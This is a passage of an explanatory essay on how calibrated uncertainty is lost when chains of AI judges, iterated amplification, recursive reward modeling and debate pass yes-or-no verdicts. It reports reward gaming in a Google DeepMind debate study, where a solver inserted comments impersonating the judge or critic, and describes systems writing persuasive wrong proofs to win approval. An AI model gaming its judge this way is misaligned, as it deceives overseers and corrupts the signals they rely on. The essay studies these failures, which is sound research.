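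A link preserves every credence only on the diagonal, where the rate of yes verdicts equals the credence, and even then it adds sampling error. With 1,000 verdicts per link on claims of one kind, the standard error is about 1.5 percentage points after one link and about 5 after ten. These errors are as likely to lower the credence as to raise it.

Engineers analyze sensor networks with the same method of repeated application. *Error Probability Bounds for Balanced Binary Relay Trees* (Zhang, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2011) follows the rates of false alarms and missed detections from level to level of a branching network. Both rates fall toward 0 if their sum starts below 1 and rise toward 1 if it starts above 1.

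### Each judge adds evidence but sees only the last verdict

Judges usually examine the claim themselves, so their own evidence might make up for what is lost in the verdicts. Engineers study whether it does using *tandem networks*, which are lines of sensors. Each sensor makes an observation, receives a message from the sensor before it and sends a message to the next. The last one decides which of two hypotheses is true.

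Suppose ten judges stand in such a line, a claim is equally likely to be true or false, and each judge gets a private signal that is right 70% of the time. The first judge follows its signal. The second sees that verdict and its own signal, which are equally reliable. If they disagree, it can do no better than pick one, so it is also right 70% of the time. The same is true of every later judge. A majority vote of the ten signals, with a coin toss for ties, would be right 90% of the time.

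More sophisticated rules can improve on 70%, but only up to a point. Drakopoulos, Ozdaglar and Tsitsiklis (2012), in *On Learning with Finite Memory*, prove that no set of rules can bring the error rate to zero if each judge sees only one previous yes-or-no verdict and the strength of any single observation is bounded. For the error rate to reach zero, judges would have to keep overturning wrong verdicts while overturning right ones less and less often. In the example, a signal that contradicts the previous verdict is only 7/3 times as likely when that verdict is wrong as when it is right, so under any rule a judge overturns right verdicts at no less than 3/7 the rate at which it overturns wrong ones.

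Arbitrarily strong observations remove this barrier. If the noise in the signals follows a normal distribution, for example, a judge will occasionally see nearly decisive evidence. In mathematics, a counterexample or a machine-checked proof would be evidence of this kind. Even then, Tarighati and Jaldén (2014), in *Bayesian Design of Tandem Networks for Distributed Detection With Multi-bit Sensor Decisions*, cite a proof that the error rate of a tandem always falls more slowly than exponentially as sensors are added. When all sensors report directly to one center, it falls exponentially. The length of the line contributes more to this slowdown than the one-bit limit on messages, since Tay, Tsitsiklis and Win (2008), in *Data Fusion Trees for Detection*, found that branching networks of limited height can keep the exponential rate with one-bit messages.

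Judges can also get past the barrier by passing on messages with more than two possible values. The information theorist Thomas Cover devised a scheme with four. Koplowitz (1975), in *Necessary and sufficient memory size for m-hypothesis testing*, showed that m + 1 values are necessary and sufficient to choose among m hypotheses, so a yes-or-no question needs three. His result concerns a single observer with limited memory who sees a series of independent yes-or-no observations, but this is mathematically the same as a line of judges.

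Suppose the judges with 70% signals may also pass on a third value, "undecided". A judge who receives "undecided" passes on its own signal. A judge who receives a yes or no repeats it if its own signal agrees, and passes on "undecided" if its signal contradicts it. If a final judge after about ten others accepts any yes or no it receives and uses its own signal only when the message is "undecided", it will be right about 81% of the time, compared with 70% before. Bringing the error to zero requires rules that change along the line, which is why Koplowitz's result allows them to vary over time.

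Access to the last two verdicts can also be enough for the answers to converge on the truth. In the scheme that Drakopoulos and colleagues constructed, judges occasionally use pairs of verdicts as a code to start a search, and they change the answer only if every signal consulted in the search supports the change. Searches become rarer and longer along the line. But judges would not arrive at such rules by themselves, because the answers don't converge on the truth if each judge only tries to be right, or even if each also cares about the accuracy of all the judges after it. If this carries over to AI, training every judge for accuracy would not be enough, and someone would have to design how the judges communicate.

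These theorems assume that the observations are independent given the truth and that messages arrive without errors. The judges must also know, or a designer must account for, how the earlier verdicts were produced. A judge with this knowledge can stay calibrated even when information is lost. In the plain yes-or-no line, a yes from the previous judge justifies a credence of 0.7, or 0.845 if the judge's own signal agrees. False confidence arises when a model learns to predict the verdict and the verdict is treated as the truth.

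### Each judge sees all the earlier verdicts

Judges who can see the record of earlier verdicts may stop adding information altogether, so a longer record isn't necessarily better. Economists call this an *information cascade*. Abhijit Banerjee described it in 1992, as did Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch.

Suppose again that signals are right 70% of the time, that judges decide one after another, and that a judge whose evidence is evenly balanced follows its own signal. The first judge says yes, which reveals a yes signal. The second also says yes, which reveals another. The credence these two signals justify is

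0.7² / (0.7² + 0.3²) = 0.49 / 0.58 = 0.845.

If the third judge gets a no signal, that signal cancels one of the two yes signals and leaves a credence of 0.7, so the judge still says yes. It would have said yes with either signal, so its verdict reveals nothing about which one it got. The fourth judge and every judge after it are in the same position. Someone who mistakes each verdict for independent evidence multiplies the odds by 7/3 every time.

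| Yes verdicts in a row from the start | Credence they justify | Credence if counted as independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.700 | 0.700 |
| 2 | 0.845 | 0.845 |
| 3 | 0.845 | 0.927 |
| 5 | 0.845 | 0.986 |
| 10 | 0.845 | 0.9998 |

In this example, ten unanimous verdicts are wrong about one time in six, but treating them as independent puts the chance of error at about one in 4,800. Each successive pair of judges has a 58% chance of starting a cascade, so nearly 99% of sequences contain one by the tenth judge. With a hundred judges, the last verdict is right only about 84.5% of the time, although a majority of their hundred signals would be right more than 99.99% of the time.

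People behave similarly. In the 1990s, the economists Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt asked participants to guess in turn which of two urns a ball had come from. Each participant saw one ball privately and heard all the earlier guesses. Cascades formed in 41 of 56 runs, some of them on the wrong urn.

Judges can learn from one another for longer when their verdicts are finer. Suppose they can also say "surely yes" or "surely no" when their credence in that answer is above 0.9. After two yes verdicts, a third judge with a yes signal reaches 0.927 and says "surely yes", while one with a no signal falls to 0.7 and says "yes". Each verdict therefore still reveals the judge's signal, and this continues until one kind of signal outnumbers the other by four, which justifies a credence of 0.967. A contrary signal then no longer changes the verdict and a cascade begins, but it is wrong only about one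 time in thirty.

In Ho Lee showed in 1993 that if judges can choose from a continuous range of actions, each action can reveal the judge's exact credence, and the sequence converges on the truth. In the example, a judge who sees a reported credence of 0.845 and whose own signal is "no" would report 0.7, and the next judge could update from that number without losing any information. Lones Smith and Peter Sørensen showed in 2000 that the strength of private signals also matters. With a limited set of actions, people eventually learn the truth if signals can be arbitrarily strong, but may settle on a wrong answer forever if they can't.

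The judges in these models decide only once. In *Rational Groupthink*, Harel, Mossel and colleagues (2014) studied whether repeated decisions would help. In each period, their agents get a new private signal, choose from a finite set of actions and then see what everyone else chose. With normally distributed signals, a group of any size eventually learns more slowly than four agents who show each other their signals. In a group of 100, the actions therefore convey at most 4% of the private information. The bound holds for any finite set of actions, so it would still apply if the agents gave grades from 0 to 7 instead of a yes or no.

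The loss comes from an early consensus that no agent has a strong enough signal to break. Each period of agreement gives every agent a little more reason to agree. Harel and colleagues prove that if a wrong consensus lasts long enough, each agent's own signals will almost certainly point strongly to the right answer, yet each will still choose the wrong one. In another version of the model, the group grows while the total information it receives in each period stays the same. If the group is large enough, everyone almost certainly follows the first-period majority from the second period on, and that majority is right at most about 84% of the time.

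### Multiplying evidence that is not independent

The agents in *Rational Groupthink* know that other people's actions are dependent and discount them correctly. A program that combines scores by a formula may not make this correction. *Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction* (Saka, 2026) tested several such formulas on cases from the European Court of Human Rights. A language model or a simpler statistical model read each paragraph of facts and gave a probability that the court had found a violation. One formula converted each probability into a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if there was a violation than if there wasn't. It then multiplied the ratios as if the paragraphs were independent.

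Multiplying about 25 likelihood ratios gave 96% of the cases a violation probability of 0.000, even though the court had found a violation in about 90% of the full test set. The probabilities also ranked cases poorly. A case with a violation scored higher than one without only 68% of the time, compared with 50% for random scores.

Saka attributes the problem partly to the formula's assumed base rate of violations. The rate was set at 89.8%, so any paragraph scored below 0.898 counted as evidence against a violation. In one case where the court found a violation, the nine paragraphs scored between 0.56 and 0.97, but the formula returned 0.121. With a base rate of 50%, the same scores would have given odds of about five million to one in favor of a violation. The base rate therefore determined the direction of the formula's error, and multiplying the scores made the result extreme.

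The repair damped each likelihood ratio by raising it to the power 1/√K, where K is the number of paragraphs, so nine paragraphs count as much as three independent ones. In the example, the probability rose from 0.121 to 0.688. Across cases, the chance of ranking a violation above a non-violation recovered from 68% to about 81%. A simple average of the scores did slightly better, at 83%.

The square root is a rule of thumb and does not measure how dependent the evidence is. For the ten verdicts in the cascade, it would give a credence of 0.936, much better than 0.9998 but still well above the 0.845 that the verdicts justify. The study's inputs were also scores for parts of a case rather than verdicts by successive judges, but the arithmetic of overcounting is the same.

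### How well the models fit trained AI judges

The iterated response curve fits a training chain quite directly, because each stage learns from the previous stage's verdicts. The cascade model fits best when a judge reads earlier verdicts before giving its own, as when an AI reviewer receives previous reviewers' grades. Trained AI judges differ from the agents in these models in three important ways, which do not all change the outcome in the same direction.

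In the models, each judge has independent evidence, but AI judges often learn from the same data or from one another. Khedar and colleagues consider several judges distilled from one teacher, or trained to imitate its answers. As the imitation improves, the accuracy of the judges' majority vote approaches the teacher's accuracy, no matter how many judges vote. Such judges can be as dependent as those in a cascade, even if they never see each other's verdicts. Khedar and colleagues recommend taking critics from a different model family and not training them on the teacher's answers. This should reduce the dependence, but models from different families may still have learned from much of the same text.

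Their own system, which forecasts how companies' product and policy changes turn out, suggests that a shared bias can grow from stage to stage. Several AI stages each read the output of earlier ones, and a final stage picks one of five outcomes. Three versions of the full system predicted that a company would keep its decision but add concessions in 62% to 80% of cases. The true share was 20%, and the best system that used only the final stage predicted this outcome 28% of the time. The two setups used different models, which weakens the comparison.

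AI judges also have an advantage over the sensors in a tandem because they can usually read the whole case. DeepSeek's proof verifier, for example, sees the proof itself, not just an opinion of it. Information that an earlier verdict discarded is still in the text, so one capable judge late in the sequence can recover it and break a cascade. But ten readings of the same proof provide less evidence than ten independent experiments, because if one reader misses a gap, others are likely to miss it too.

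The last difference is that none of these models allows for optimization against the judge. Their signals come from nature and don't change in response to the verdict, while a system in training changes its output to win approval. Suppose half of a system's proofs are right, and a judge accepts 90% of the right ones and 10% of the wrong ones. A yes then means a 90% chance that the proof is right. If the system learns to write more persuasive wrong proofs and the judge accepts 60% of them, a yes means only a 60% chance. Anyone who still relies on the original 90% will be overconfident, even if they correctly allowed for every dependence between the judges.

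## What happens when a hard question is split into sub-questions answered yes or no?

In the chains described so far, every judge assessed the same claim. Iterated amplification and recursive reward modeling instead give each system part of a problem, and a person or another model combines the results. If the final answer depends on ten subanswers, rounding each to yes or no can distort it much more than rounding once would.

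### How iterated amplification passes answers up

Iterated amplification trains a model X to predict the answers that a person, H, reaches with the help of copies of X. In the version that Christiano and colleagues built, H reads the answer to each subquestion before asking the next, and writes a final answer after a fixed number of rounds. A second model, H′, imitates H and follows the same steps to produce X's training data.

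X answers at random at first, so H can answer only the questions that H can handle without help. X learns those answers, H uses them to answer slightly harder questions, and X then learns the new answers too.

Doubt can disappear when X gives H a subanswer, and again when the final answer becomes X's training target. In the experiments, both were short strings of symbols with no probability attached. One task gave X a way of shuffling 64 items and asked where an item would end up after repeated shuffles. To find the item's position after 20 shuffles, a hand-written algorithm standing in for H asked for its position after ten, and then where an item in that position would be after ten more. Suppose X gives position 17 a probability of 60% and position 42 a probability of 40%, and answers "17". The second subquestion is then only about position 17. If X is certain of the second answer, the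 final answer will look certain too, although it depends on a first answer with a 60% chance of being right.

The algorithm could return a question mark when the subanswers were inconsistent or inconclusive. The question mark resembles the "undecided" message that helped the line of judges in the previous section, but it doesn't distinguish a credence of 0.6 from complete ignorance. The experiments also didn't test uncertain yes-or-no subanswers. When the algorithm asked yes-or-no subquestions, such as whether a direct link joined two points in a network, it got the correct answers directly instead of asking X.

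### How recursive reward modeling trains its helpers

The helpers in iterated amplification are copies of the model in training, while recursive reward modeling uses separate agents with narrower jobs. Leike and colleagues give the example of an agent that runs experiments and writes a research paper. Its developers would first train another agent to review papers, using a person's evaluations of sample reviews. The person would then evaluate research papers with that agent's help, and the developers would train the research agent using a reward model learned from those evaluations.

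| Scheme | What passes | From whom to whom | Form in the original paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iterated amplification | Subanswer | Copy of X to the person or H′ | A short string of symbols, or a question mark |
| Iterated amplification | Final answer | The person or H′ to X, as a training target | The same |
| Recursive reward modeling | Help with an evaluation | Previous agent to the person | Open: background facts, a summary, the solution to a subproblem |
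| Recursive reward modeling | Evaluation | The person to the reward model | Open; yes or no in a simplified comparison with formal logic |
| Recursive reward modeling | Reward | Reward model to the next agent | A number |

The form of the help is left open, so a reviewer could tell the person it has a credence of 0.6 that the statistics are sound, or simply call them sound. Leike and colleagues want reward models to express uncertainty, so that an agent can consult the person or act cautiously when uncertainty is high. But like any model trained on verdicts, a reward model can predict the person's approval with certainty even when the reviewer was unsure of the statistics.

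Leike and colleagues also warn that the division must be exhaustive, because the new agent may do anything in any respect that nobody evaluates. Failing to check a claim that a conclusion needs has the same effect as giving that claim a credence of 1. They suggest that one agent propose a way to divide the evaluation and another look for what is missing.

### Ten steps that must all hold, and ten routes of which one is enough

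Suppose a proof depends on ten independent steps, and a calibrated helper has a credence of 0.8 in each. The probability that all ten hold is 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.107. If the helper answers "yes" whenever its credence is above 0.5, it answers "yes" ten times, and the person concludes that the proof is right. A model trained on such conclusions learns a credence near 1 for proofs that are wrong about nine times in ten.

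Rounding can also make a likely claim look false. Suppose an attacker can enter a company's network if any one of ten independent routes works, and the helper gives each route a 0.2 probability of working. The probability that at least one works is 1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.893. The helper answers "no" ten times, and the person concludes that the network is secure.

The person would reach the right verdict in both cases by combining the credences first and rounding only the result. With three steps at 0.8, the proof's overall probability is 0.512, which rounds to "yes", the same verdict as rounding each step. With four steps, it is 0.41, which rounds to "no", but rounding each step first wrongly gives "yes".

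A different threshold for the helper would fix one example but not both. Ten equally likely steps give a proof at least an even chance only if each has a credence of at least 0.933, while ten equally likely routes give an attacker an even chance if each has a credence of only 0.067. A helper that receives only one subquestion isn't told how many others there are, or whether the person needs all of them to be true or just one, so it can't choose the right threshold.

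The person could also learn from experience how often a step that gets a yes is correct. Suppose half of these steps have a credence of 0.9 and half have 0.6, as in the thousand claims earlier. Their average probability is then 0.75, so the person gives a proof with ten such steps a probability of 0.75¹⁰ = 0.056. That figure is calibrated over many proofs if strong and weak steps are mixed at random. But the person also gives 0.056 to a proof with ten steps at 0.9, which has a probability of 0.349, and to one with ten steps at 0.6, which has a probability of 0.006.

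### Why ten separate credences are not enough

Passing on a credence for each sub-question, instead of a yes or no, solves the problem of lost uncertainty only if the claims are independent. If ten claims each have a credence of 0.8, the probability that all ten are true can be anywhere from 0 to 0.8.

The highest value occurs when the claims are either all true or all false. If all ten steps of a proof use the same lemma, and only the lemma is in doubt, the proof is right with probability 0.8. The lowest value occurs when the claims can't all be true. Suppose an auditor knows that exactly two of ten invoices are forged, but not which two. Each invoice has an 80% chance of being genuine, but all ten cannot be. For ten alternatives with a credence of 0.2 each, the probability that at least one holds can be anywhere from 0.2 to 1.

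Random sampling can preserve the uncertainty without anyone passing probabilities if the steps are independent, but it can fail if they aren't. Suppose each copy of X answers "yes" with a probability equal to its credence, 0.8, and H accepts the proof only after ten yeses. If the steps are independent, H accepts in 10.7% of sessions, and a model trained on many sessions learns the correct credence of 0.107. If all ten steps depend on one lemma, the correct credence is 0.8, but the model still learns 0.107 because the copies draw their answers separately.

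The person can fix this by asking for conditional credences: how likely the first step is, how likely the second is if the first holds, how likely the third is if the first two hold, and so on. The product of the ten answers is exactly the probability that all ten steps hold, however the steps depend on one another. For the shared lemma, the answers are 0.8 followed by nine 1s. For the invoices, they are 8/10, 7/9, 6/8 and so on down to 0 for the ninth, since if the first eight are genuine, the last two must be the forgeries. Iterated amplification could use this method, because H asks the subquestions one after another and could include the earlier claims as assumptions in each new one.

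Reporting the source of the doubt can be easier than describing how the answers depend on one another. Suppose ten claims all fail if a certain assumption is false, and each holds independently with probability 0.889 if the assumption is true. If the credence in the assumption is 0.9, the credence in each claim is 0.8, and the probability that all ten hold is 0.9 × 0.889¹⁰ = 0.28. This calculation needs only eleven numbers, whereas a full description of how ten yes-or-no claims can depend on one another takes 1,023. But someone has to notice the shared assumption, which is hard for helpers that each see only one subquestion.

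When several helpers have evidence about the same claim, the person also needs to know how much each credence depends on the evidence and how much on the helper's starting probability. *Multistage Inference Models for Intelligence Analysis* (Johnson and Halpin, 1974), written for the US Army, describes a model that keeps the two separate. Each stage passes up how probable the evidence is under each hypothesis, and only the last stage turns this into a probability for the hypothesis. Suppose two helpers start from a base rate of 0.2, and each finds independent evidence that is four times as likely if the claim is true. Each helper arrives at a credence of 0.5. Averaging the two credences also gives 0.5, but the two pieces of evidence together justify 0.8.

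### What repetition and voting can cure

Splitting a question also lets ordinary mistakes accumulate. If an answer needs ten helpers, each helper fails 1% of the time, and any failure spoils the result, the answer will be wrong 9.6% of the time. Repeated rounds of amplification could bring the failure rate close to 100%.

In 2016 Paul Christiano proposed a remedy called *reliability amplification*. Three copies of an agent discuss a decision, and each proposes an action. The copies then vote on which proposals to approve, and the system chooses at random among those with the most approvals. In the best case, the result is bad only if at least two copies fail. If each copy fails independently 1% of the time, this happens about 0.03% of the time, so a combination of ten such groups would fail only about 0.3% of the time.

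Christiano was concerned with agents that occasionally act against their users' intentions, and he listed several limits to voting among copies of an agent. The sound copies must be able to recognize good proposals, which is difficult when there are many acceptable answers. If there are 99 good answers and one bad one, and the copies with good answers can't agree, voting can't reduce the failure rate below 1%. An unsound copy must also not be much more capable than the others. Finally, failures must be rare on each question, because voting makes failure more likely on the kinds of questions where the copies usually fail.

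Doubt that comes from missing knowledge does not meet this last condition, because every copy lacks the same information. Suppose first that ten claims are all true, and that a copy of X recognizes each one in 80% of its attempts and misses it through random slips in the other 20%. Single attempts get all ten claims right 10.7% of the time. A majority vote of nine attempts gets a given claim right 98% of the time, which raises the chance of getting all ten right to 82%.

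Now suppose the copies make no slips but can't tell whether the claims are true. They have a calibrated credence of 0.8 in each claim and answer "yes" with that probability. A majority of nine again accepts all ten claims 82% of the time, but if the claims are independent, all ten are true only 10.7% of the time. A model trained on the majority answers learns a credence of 0.82 in both cases, which is reasonable in the first case but much too high in the second.

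More votes can't show which case applies, because the copies answer yes to each claim about 80% of the time either way. Telling the cases apart takes known answers or new information, such as a reference the copies haven't seen.

Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models*, state conditions under which repetition works for AI judges. A model proposes k candidates for the next step of a solution. Critics remove candidates they consider unsound, and a comparator picks the better of each remaining pair by a majority of r votes. At least one candidate must be useful, and a single comparison must favor a useful candidate over a useless one with probability at least ½ + σ, where σ is greater than 0. The repeated judgments must also be independent, given the candidates. If each unsound candidate survives all the critics with probability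 s, then

chance of a wrong choice ≤ chance that no candidate is useful + k² × s × e^(−2rσ²).

The last term shrinks as r grows, so even a weak preference is enough with many votes. For a solution with several steps, the total error is at most this figure times the number of steps.

In the main experiment, the small model GPT-5.4 nano wrote eight patches for each of 500 software problems. A single attempt solved 67.0% of the problems, and at least one of the eight patches was correct for 79.0%. Critics and comparators chose a correct patch for 76.4%, which is 78% of the possible gain over a single attempt. In 89% of the failures, none of the eight patches was correct, so better judging could not have helped.

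In another experiment, Sunkaraneni and colleagues used a fixed pool of patches from another model and gave the comparator access to the rest of the code, which it had lacked before. Its accuracy on pairs of one correct and one incorrect patch rose from 54% to 59%, with ties counted as half, and the share of the possible gain that it recovered rose from 24% to 40%. If the comparator had a 59% chance of being right on every pair and its errors were independent, a majority of 81 votes would be right about 95% of the time. But if it were always right on 59% of the pairs and always wrong on the other 41%, a majority of any size would still be right 59% of the time. Only the first comparator satisfies the theorem, which requires an advantage on every pair.

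Coarse scores also became less useful as the number of candidate solutions grew. On school mathematics problems, critics scored each solution separately. As the pool grew from two solutions per problem to eight, the share of problems with a tie for the top score rose from 56% to 93%, and the critics recovered less of the possible gain. Comparing solutions in pairs recovered 77% to 80% of that gain at every pool size.

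### How people combine uncertain stages

A person given every probability may still combine them badly. Johnson and Halpin tested this with 18 enlisted men and 24 problems about identifying a military unit. The soldiers were told the type of a company, a battalion or a division, and estimated the probability that the division was of a given type. A company belongs to a battalion and a battalion to a division, so soldiers told about a company had to make two intermediate inferences. The more intermediate inferences a problem required, the more extreme the soldiers' estimates were compared with the answer from Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on evidence.

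A simplified case with two types at each level shows what they missed. Suppose the two types of division are equally common, and the type at each level predicts the type at the next with 80% accuracy. The type of company then predicts the type of division correctly with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, since two wrong inferences cancel out. With a third link, the probability falls to 0.61. Someone who picks the more likely type at each stage and treats it as certain will report 0.8 regardless of the number of links.

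Psychologists call this the *best-guess* strategy. *The Effect of Data Source Reliability on Intuitive Inference* (Johnson, 1974) describes it, citing a 1972 paper by J. H. Steiger and C. F. Gettys. *Behavioral Decision Theory* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1977), a review of the field, reports that estimates in multistage problems were consistently too extreme and attributes this to the best-guess strategy. People also neglect less likely possibilities when they make predictions about things they can't classify for certain. In experiments by Murphy and Ross, described in *Reasoning with uncertain categories*, changing the properties of the less likely category did not change people's predictions. The shuffling algorithm in iterated amplification made the same mistake in the earlier example when it followed up position 17 and dropped position 42.

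However, people are not always overconfident when they combine evidence. In Johnson's own experiment, participants used reports from sources of known reliability to judge which of two hypotheses was more likely. Each participant (21 in total according to Johnson and Halpin, 22 according to Johnson's full report) worked through 60 problems. The odds they gave were mostly too cautious. But they reduced their odds too little as the sources became less reliable, and at the lowest reliability their estimates were generally too extreme.

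The arithmetic of unreliable sources is unintuitive. Suppose an event has a probability of 0.9 under one hypothesis and 0.1 under the other, so seeing it would justify odds of 9 to 1. A source that reports correctly 60% of the time says it occurred. The probability of this report is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58 under the first hypothesis and 0.42 under the second, so the report justifies odds of only 1.4 to 1. Someone who multiplies the original odds by 0.6 gets 5.4 to 1. Participants' answers correlated with Bayes' rule at 0.31 on average, but at 0.65 and 0.80 with two rules that used reliability as a multiplier.

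Johnson and Halpin recommended that people judge each piece of evidence and let a computer combine their judgments. In a trial of such a system, intelligence officers read 50 messages and estimated whether an enemy would attack, defend or withdraw. Officers who used the system gave higher probabilities to what the enemy actually did, and identified it sooner. But the researchers had supplied the probabilities that linked the stages, and cautioned that this might have biased the comparison. In iterated amplification, H could likewise let a program do the multiplication. If H combines the answers by best guess instead, H′ will learn to do the same and repeat the error in every training target it produces.

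### How errors grow with depth

Christiano and colleagues measured accuracy separately by how many splits a question needed. At each depth, the person or algorithm working with copies of X was slightly less accurate than X was one level below, because several subanswers all had to be right. X alone was even less accurate at that depth, because it was imitating this combination.

In 2021, OpenAI tried a similar method on entire novels in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues). The researchers divided each book into short passages. A model summarized the passages, then summarized groups of those summaries, and continued until it had one summary of the whole book. People trained the model partly by choosing the better of two summaries, and they judged each one only against the text the model had received. After the first round, that text was made of summaries,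 so a new summary could be perfectly faithful to its source and still be wrong about the book.

In one error, a model that saw only a short passage of *Pride and Prejudice* summarized a request for a character's hand as a marriage proposal. The chapter makes clear that she was being asked to dance. Someone reading only that passage might reasonably have been unsure, but the summary mentioned only marriage. A model at the next level could not have recovered the other reading without returning to the book.

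People rated summaries of whole books significantly lower than the results of any single subtask. Just over 5% of the best model's book summaries received a 6 out of 7, and the model's summaries were on average significantly worse than those written by people. Wu and colleagues attribute the drop to errors that accumulated at each level.

These results concern accuracy and quality, and calibration can fail differently. To test calibration by depth, researchers would have to record a credence at each level and compare it with ground truth separately for each number of splits. In the ten-step proof, the helper's credence of 0.8 in each step is perfectly calibrated, so researchers who tested only the individual steps would find no error. But the model trained on the final verdicts has a credence near 1 in proofs that are right 10.7% of the time.

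## Does a debate with a single winner keep the judge's uncertainty?

Debate is meant to help a judge who can't answer a question alone by presenting opposing arguments, rather than by splitting the question into parts. In the game that Irving and colleagues proposed, the judge names one winner, and each debater trains to maximize its probability of winning. Uncertainty can be lost both in what the debaters say and in the judge's verdict.

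### Why winning does not reward doubt

Suppose a debater must answer yes or no, and the judge sides with the right answer 80% of the time. A debater with a credence of 0.6 in "yes" wins with probability 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.56 if it argues for "yes", and with probability 0.44 if it argues for "no". With a credence of 0.99, the figures are 0.794 and 0.206. The debater therefore argues for "yes" whether its credence is 0.6 or 0.99.

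If the judge is biased, the debater may have the best chance of winning by arguing for an answer it thinks is wrong. Suppose the judge accepts "yes" 90% of the time when "yes" is correct and 55% of the time when it is wrong. Arguing for "yes" then wins more than half the time in either case, so a debater with a credence of only 0.1 in "yes" still argues for it.

### Could "about 60% likely" win?

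Letting debaters state probabilities does not by itself preserve uncertainty when only one debater can win. Suppose two debaters both think a claim has a 0.6 probability of being true, and whoever states the probability closer to the truth wins. If one says 0.6 and the other says 1, the second wins whenever the claim is true, which is 60% of the time. Saying 1 beats any lower number equally often, so both debaters end up saying 1. Comparing Brier scores would not change this, because the closer number always has the smaller penalty. A proper scoring rule rewards honesty only if the reward depends on the size of the score, and here it depends only on who scored better.

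Honest reporting becomes the best strategy again if the reward depends on the margin of victory. Each debater's reward could be its opponent's Brier penalty minus its own. The game is still zero-sum, but the probability a debater states now affects only its own penalty, which is lowest on average when the debater states its true credence. For example, if the opponent says 1, a debater with a credence of 0.6 can expect a reward of 0.40 − 0.24 = 0.16 from saying 0.6, and 0 from saying 1.

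Developers want to use debate for questions whose answers they can't look up, so they have to rely on the judge's credence instead of the true answer. If one debater says 0.6 and the other says 1, a judge with a credence of 0.6 can work out that 0.6 has the lower expected penalty and pick the debater who said it. "About 60% likely" can therefore win even though the verdict is a single bit, because the probability is part of the answer being judged. But if the judge first rounds its credence to "yes" and then asks who was closer, the debater who said 1 always wins.

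Early work on debate went partway toward such a rule. In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe research at OpenAI on how non-experts can get correct answers from experts. They changed the game so that the judge decides which of two answers is better, not whether an answer is true. They did this to handle questions where an answer's truth depends on definitions, but a judge who treats overconfidence as a fault could also use the rule to prefer a hedged answer.

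Any rule of this kind needs debaters that can state sensible odds, which language models are not yet good at. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025), models placed a private bet from 0 to 100 on their own victory after each of three speeches. Two well-calibrated debaters' bets should add up to about 100 on average, but both debaters tended to expect a win. *Enhancing Multi-Agent Debate System Performance via Confidence Expression* (2025) had models attach confidence scores to their answers, and the raw scores often failed to show which model knew more. For one pair of models, correcting the scores with Platt scaling, which fits a curve to known results, raised final accuracy from 80.1% to 83.5%.

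Discussion can also make confidence less informative. In *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), several copies of a model discussed problems without a judge. On one set of exam questions, the model Qwen was 4.2 points more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones when it revised them alone, but only 1.4 points more when it revised them in a group. Another model, Ministral, got 14.4% of a set of mathematics problems right but reported an average confidence of 98.1.

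### What happened when Google DeepMind trained with debate

In August 2026, Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported how debate affects a model trained on a judge's verdicts. The model in training, similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash, played both the solver and the critic. The judge, the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, stayed fixed. The problems resembled those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong high-school students, and the judge could solve about 67% of them itself. The solver started slightly below that level and soon passed it.

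The researchers compared debate with two alternatives. In one, the judge assessed the solution without hearing a critic. In the other, a program checked the final answer against the true one, which indicates the best result to expect.

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge after a debate | 74.7% |
| True answers | 77.3% |

Debate therefore recovered about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the true answers. The difference was larger after accuracy peaked. With the judge alone, the reward kept rising while accuracy fell. The solver learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or the critic, and about 90% of its solutions contained them by 30% of the way through training. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500. Kenton and colleagues used the Matthews correlation coefficient to measure how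 closely the verdicts matched the truth. It is 1 for perfect verdicts and 0 for verdicts unrelated to the truth. The coefficient fell steadily with the judge alone, but with debate it stayed stable for much longer and the solver's accuracy held near its peak.

False confidence can grow during training because a "yes" earns the same reward even as it becomes less reliable. Debate slowed this decline in reliability, but only after the researchers limited the critic to between 50 and 150 words. Without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won on almost every problem, because the judge was biased toward long texts. However, the limit can also prevent the critic from explaining a subtle error properly.

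Rewarding the critic for winning discouraged honest agreement. The critic's default instructions were to confirm correct solutions, but its reward was the share of votes against the solver, so it gained little by confirming one. It often conceded early in training but rarely did by the end. A prompt that openly asked for the strongest case against the solution led to the same behavior. When a critic objects to nearly everything, the judge can still learn something from the content of an objection, but almost nothing from the fact that the critic objected.

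The researchers also found that the critic learned to classify solutions reasonably well when rewarded for doing so correctly, but improved only slowly when rewarded for convincing the judge of the correct verdict. They suggest that the judge's verdicts may have been too noisy or too hard to change.

In preliminary experiments, letting an undecided judge declare a draw did no better than using the judge alone. After training, Kenton and colleagues keep only the solver's first answer and discard the rest of the debate, so a user sees neither the critic's objections nor how the judge voted. The solver's instructions ask for one final answer without a probability. The study measured the accuracy of the solver and the judge but not the solver's calibration, so it doesn't show whether the trained solver could tell which of its answers were likely to be wrong.

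### What a share of eight votes measures

The reward in this study was the solver's share of eight votes by the judge, which is finer-grained than a single yes-or-no verdict. The judge was prompted to give only the winner's name, so any information about its uncertainty had to come from disagreement among the votes.

The share of yes votes equals the judge's credence, on average, only if the judge votes yes with probability equal to that credence. Most judges will fall somewhere between voting this way and always picking the likelier side. With the noisy thresholds described earlier, an average share of 0.75 corresponds to a credence of 0.57 if the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, and 0.70 if it is 0.3. Someone who sees six yes votes out of eight can't tell which of these credences applies without comparing many vote shares with true answers.

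Even with ideal votes, eight is a small sample. If a judge has a credence of 0.6 in the solver and votes for it with that probability, the solver gets six or more of the eight votes about 32% of the time. Averaging over many debates removes this noise, but not an error that all eight readings share.

There is a further loss that better voting can't prevent. A model trained to predict the share would learn 0.6, but the solver trains to earn the share, which has a different effect. Suppose a problem has two possible answers and the judge's votes match its credences of 0.6 and 0.4. If the solver gives the first answer with probability π, its average reward is

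0.6π + 0.4(1 − π),

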